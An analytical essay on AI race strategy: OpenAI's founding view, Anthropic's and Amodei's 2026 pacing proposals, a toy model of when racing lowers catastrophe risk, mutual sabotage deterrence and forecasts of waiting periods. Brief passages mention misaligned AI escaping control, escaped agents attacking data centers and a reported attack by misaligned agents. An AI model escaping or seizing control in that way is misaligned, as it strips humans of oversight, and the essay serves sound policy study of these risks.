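According to Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, OpenAI's founders concluded that many competing systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, because good AIs would work together to stop bad ones. They did not plan to protect the world with a single AI of their own. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI." Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes Levy asking whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil." Altman replied by comparing the AIs to people, who protect one another from Dr. Evils. Greg Brockman, another founder, was more tentative in 2016, writing that many agents with similar capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in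 check" but that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers.

It is hard to both beat Google and give everyone similar AI, because a company that shares everything has no lead. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, recognized part of this problem in January 2016. He wrote that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a huge amount of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. That would keep dangerous methods from such a person, but it would also leave fewer people with an AI that could stop them.

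Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave a different reason for working at the frontier. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in AIs near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence.

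This is an argument for being close to the frontier, but not necessarily first. Anthropic also warned that safety research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before selling it. The company wrote that if alignment proved practically impossible, its job would be to provide the evidence and sound the alarm.

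Part of Anthropic's case has weakened since 2023, when it said that effective research required developing large models internally because researchers have to inspect and retrain them. Outsiders can now inspect and retrain open-weight models that are about three months behind the best closed ones. They still can't study the newest models during training unless a company gives them access.

In November 2026, Amodei rejected the racing argument as an account of Anthropic's strategy. He wrote that the company's "race to the top" is meant to show that companies can behave responsibly and to use competition to make others follow, not to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. For example, he asks new employees who came because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost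 always become more interested in the practice.

In the same essay, however, Amodei calls well-directed AI systems "among our best tools for defending against AI that's built carelessly." He also opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." The first statement is the milder view that AI is one useful part of defense. The second is a reason to care who builds AI first, but it concerns governments that might misuse AI more than AIs that nobody controls.

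Amodei acknowledges that a race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, which leads others to do both. This objection depends less on Anthropic's intentions than on how its rivals respond. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate," and because Amodei admits that a company in second place can also set an example.

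### When racing makes people safer

A small model shows what the racing argument has to assume. It uses four probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that the careful developer's own AI is aligned.
- *s* is the chance that this AI, if aligned, stops a misaligned rival.
- *q* is the chance that a misaligned rival appears if the careful developer does not race.
- *q′* is the same chance if it does race.

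If the careful developer races, there are two ways to reach a catastrophe. Its own AI can be misaligned, or its AI can be aligned but fail to stop a rival:

chance of catastrophe = (1 − a) + a × q′ × (1 − s)

Racing is safer only if this is less than *q*. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.5, *q′* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.8. If *a* is 0.6, the chance of catastrophe is 48.4 percent, slightly below the 50 percent without racing. If *a* is 0.55, the chance is 52.7 percent, so not racing would be safer.

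The next table gives the chance of alignment at which racing breaks even. These numbers are also invented.

| Chance of a misaligned rival without racing | With racing | Break-even if the defender always wins | If it wins 80% of the time | If it wins half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 58% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | 10% | 12% | 19% |

Someone who is sure that others will build a misaligned AI can justify racing even with an AI that is very likely to be misaligned, but someone who thinks the world has a good chance without racing needs to be very confident in the developer. In the first row, if the defender wins only half the time, racing is no better than staying out, even if the defender is certain to be aligned.

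These probabilities are also connected. Suppose a rival will definitely build a superintelligence if the careful developer stays out, and every developer has the same chance of getting alignment wrong. Then the chance that the careful developer's own AI is misaligned is already *q*. Racing adds the risk that a rival defeats an aligned defender, so it can only make things worse. A pessimist who expects rivals to fail because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence has the same reason to expect the careful developer to fail.

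The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that careful developers are better at alignment, though they may not have to be much better. In the middle row, a developer whose AI wins 80 percent of the time needs only a 58 percent chance of success to break even against a rival with a 50 percent chance. But nobody can estimate such chances to within eight percentage points, and a company founded on the belief that it is more careful than others is not a neutral judge of its own chances.

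Several developers can also accept the argument at the same time, each counting the others among the dangerous rivals that justify its own haste. OpenAI's founders wanted to get ahead of Google, and people who left OpenAI then founded one of its main competitors. If three companies each have an independent 60 percent chance of building an aligned AI, the chance that all three succeed is only 22 percent.

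Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, has called the competition a suicide race, in which everyone loses if anyone builds superintelligence without knowing how to control it. In the model, this means *a* is close to zero for everybody. In October 2026 Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Whether leaving helps depends on how much these employees improve their company's chance of alignment, compared with how much they speed up its progress and so push its rivals to hurry.

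### How much safety a lead can buy

The model treats *a* as fixed, but a race can change it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much work to put into safety, and that work slows it down. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

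When two teams know how capable they both are, the leader can afford

safety = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. Safety here is the chance that the AI does no harm, and the lead is measured as a share of the work that complete safety would take.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The rival could get ahead by choosing a level just below 0.3, which would give it about a 30 percent chance of a safe AI of its own. If *e* is 0.4, letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the rival, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If *e* is 1, letting the leader win is worth nothing to the rival, so it will keep cutting safety unless the leader lowers its own level to 0.2.

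Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly links safety to having a lead in "The Free World Must Prevail," a section of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wants the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China so that they can "cash in" part of the lead when safety requires it, for example by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion. He argues that a two-year lead would give them time for this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin.

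If complete safety took two years of extra work, which is a guess, the formula would give these results:

| Lead over the nearest rival | Safety if losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 months | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead allows more caution. But halving the enmity does as much good as doubling the lead, and an openly declared race for dominance is likely to increase enmity. The lead is also short. The best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the best public closed ones, a gap that would cover only half of a six-month delay, though unreleased American models may make the true lead longer.

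A lead also helps only the developer that keeps it. Aschenbrenner himself warned that poor security at American companies made it "trivial" for China to steal their methods, and perhaps the models themselves. A country that raced without fixing this would be doing research for its rival, which could then run the stolen AI with less caution and overtake the developer that had made it.

### Racing against China

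Aschenbrenner's main fear is that an authoritarian government will control superintelligence, although he also worries that humans will lose control of it. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or perhaps even months, could be as decisive.

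He calls a safety treaty with China "fanciful" because the gains from cheating would be too great. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, both kept thousands of weapons, so neither could have gained the power to win by secretly building more, but a secret AI project might give one side that power. He would therefore negotiate only when the United States was clearly about to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in exchange for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

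Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. China might start a preventive war before the United States won the race. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. And Washington would have to want a safety regime after winning, but the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. If it weren't, the United States would lose control of the superintelligence it had built.

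The race may also be partly imaginary. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States were almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. If China isn't racing yet, an American race could cause it to start, which could make *q′* much higher than *q*. Critch made a similar point about the fear that planning a pivotal act creates.

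*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more transparent race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Kreps's argument requires transparency, which competitors have good reason to avoid. Her argument is also about wars between states, and a shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for alignment research.

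In the same collection, James Fearon gives a reason not to panic about coming second. He thinks that even a state with AGI could not be confident of destroying all of an opponent's nuclear weapons, because it could never rehearse the attack and the opponent could use decoys and unpredictable movements. A nuclear-armed country that lost the race would still be dangerous to invade. This reasoning does not apply to a misaligned AI, which would have no cities for the country to destroy in retaliation.

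### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a dangerous project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their plan, each major power threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

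A government might start with spies or cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb a rival's data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this will happen anyway, because no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by agreeing which projects are acceptable, moving data centers away from cities, and using AI to help with inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists.

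If the threat worked, racing would be pointless because nobody could win, and governments would not need an aligned AI to enforce the threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that without such restraint, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people said during the Cold War that they would rather be dead than Red.

Sabotage is a reliable deterrent only if a government would notice the project, understand how dangerous it is, be willing to attack, and do enough damage. If each of these has an independent 80 percent chance, sabotage would succeed only 41 percent of the time. The threat would also lose credibility if rivals knew the odds were that poor.

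Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would act in time. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China seem unlikely to risk nuclear war over a computing project that looks harmless. They might take that risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way, but by then it could be too late. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who study AI policy, have also argued that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and MIRI's David Abecassis has described how the plan would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence.

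Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know who carried it out. The threat of retaliation therefore does little to deter saboteurs. A government could also mistake an attack by escaped AI agents for sabotage by its rival.

Even successful sabotage only delays a project. A country that lost six months to a cyberattack could rebuild, protect its computers better and try again. The delay helps if researchers use it to solve alignment or governments use it to reach an agreement, but repeated attacks would make cooperation on either much harder.

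### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. In September, Amodei agreed that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the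 risk.

Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. In doing so, he concedes that a careful company in a competitive race cannot be as careful as it should be. In the model's terms, he expects slower progress to raise *a*, and he wants others to slow down too so that careful developers do not fall behind.

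Amodei's November essay added a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei called this "a control rod," after the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company has also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

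Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
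|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. All these figures are uncertain and depend on companies applying the waits throughout the takeoff.

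None of the measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to how long companies waited after each new model, they would have to wait nearly six months each time to gain one year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic has offered to slow to 85, when the driver should stop.

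A company that slows down alone may also lose the ability to defend anyone. In the racing model, again with invented numbers, suppose slowing down raises the chance of alignment from 55 to 70 percent but leaves the company so far behind that its AI would stop a misaligned rival only half the time.

| Policy | Own AI is aligned (a) | Misaligned rival appears (q′) | Defender stops it (s) | Chance of catastrophe |
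|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone races | 55% | 70% | 80% | 52.7% |
| One careful company slows down | 70% | 70% | 50% | 54.5% |
| All the leading companies slow down | 70% | 60% | 80% | 38.4% |

With these numbers, the careful company makes the world slightly less safe if it slows down alone, but much safer if it persuades the others to slow down too. Slowing down alone could still be worthwhile if it made an agreement more likely. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly because it lets the company practice the technique before a law requires a longer wait.

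Amodei's essay rarely mentions international coordination, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland disagrees because he believes that aligning superintelligence safely would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

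If the talks failed and China was determined to build superintelligence regardless, Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow China down. He therefore accepts a limited form of racing as a last resort. The United States would need good intelligence about Chinese projects to follow this plan, because overestimating them would lead it to move faster than necessary and leave less time for alignment.
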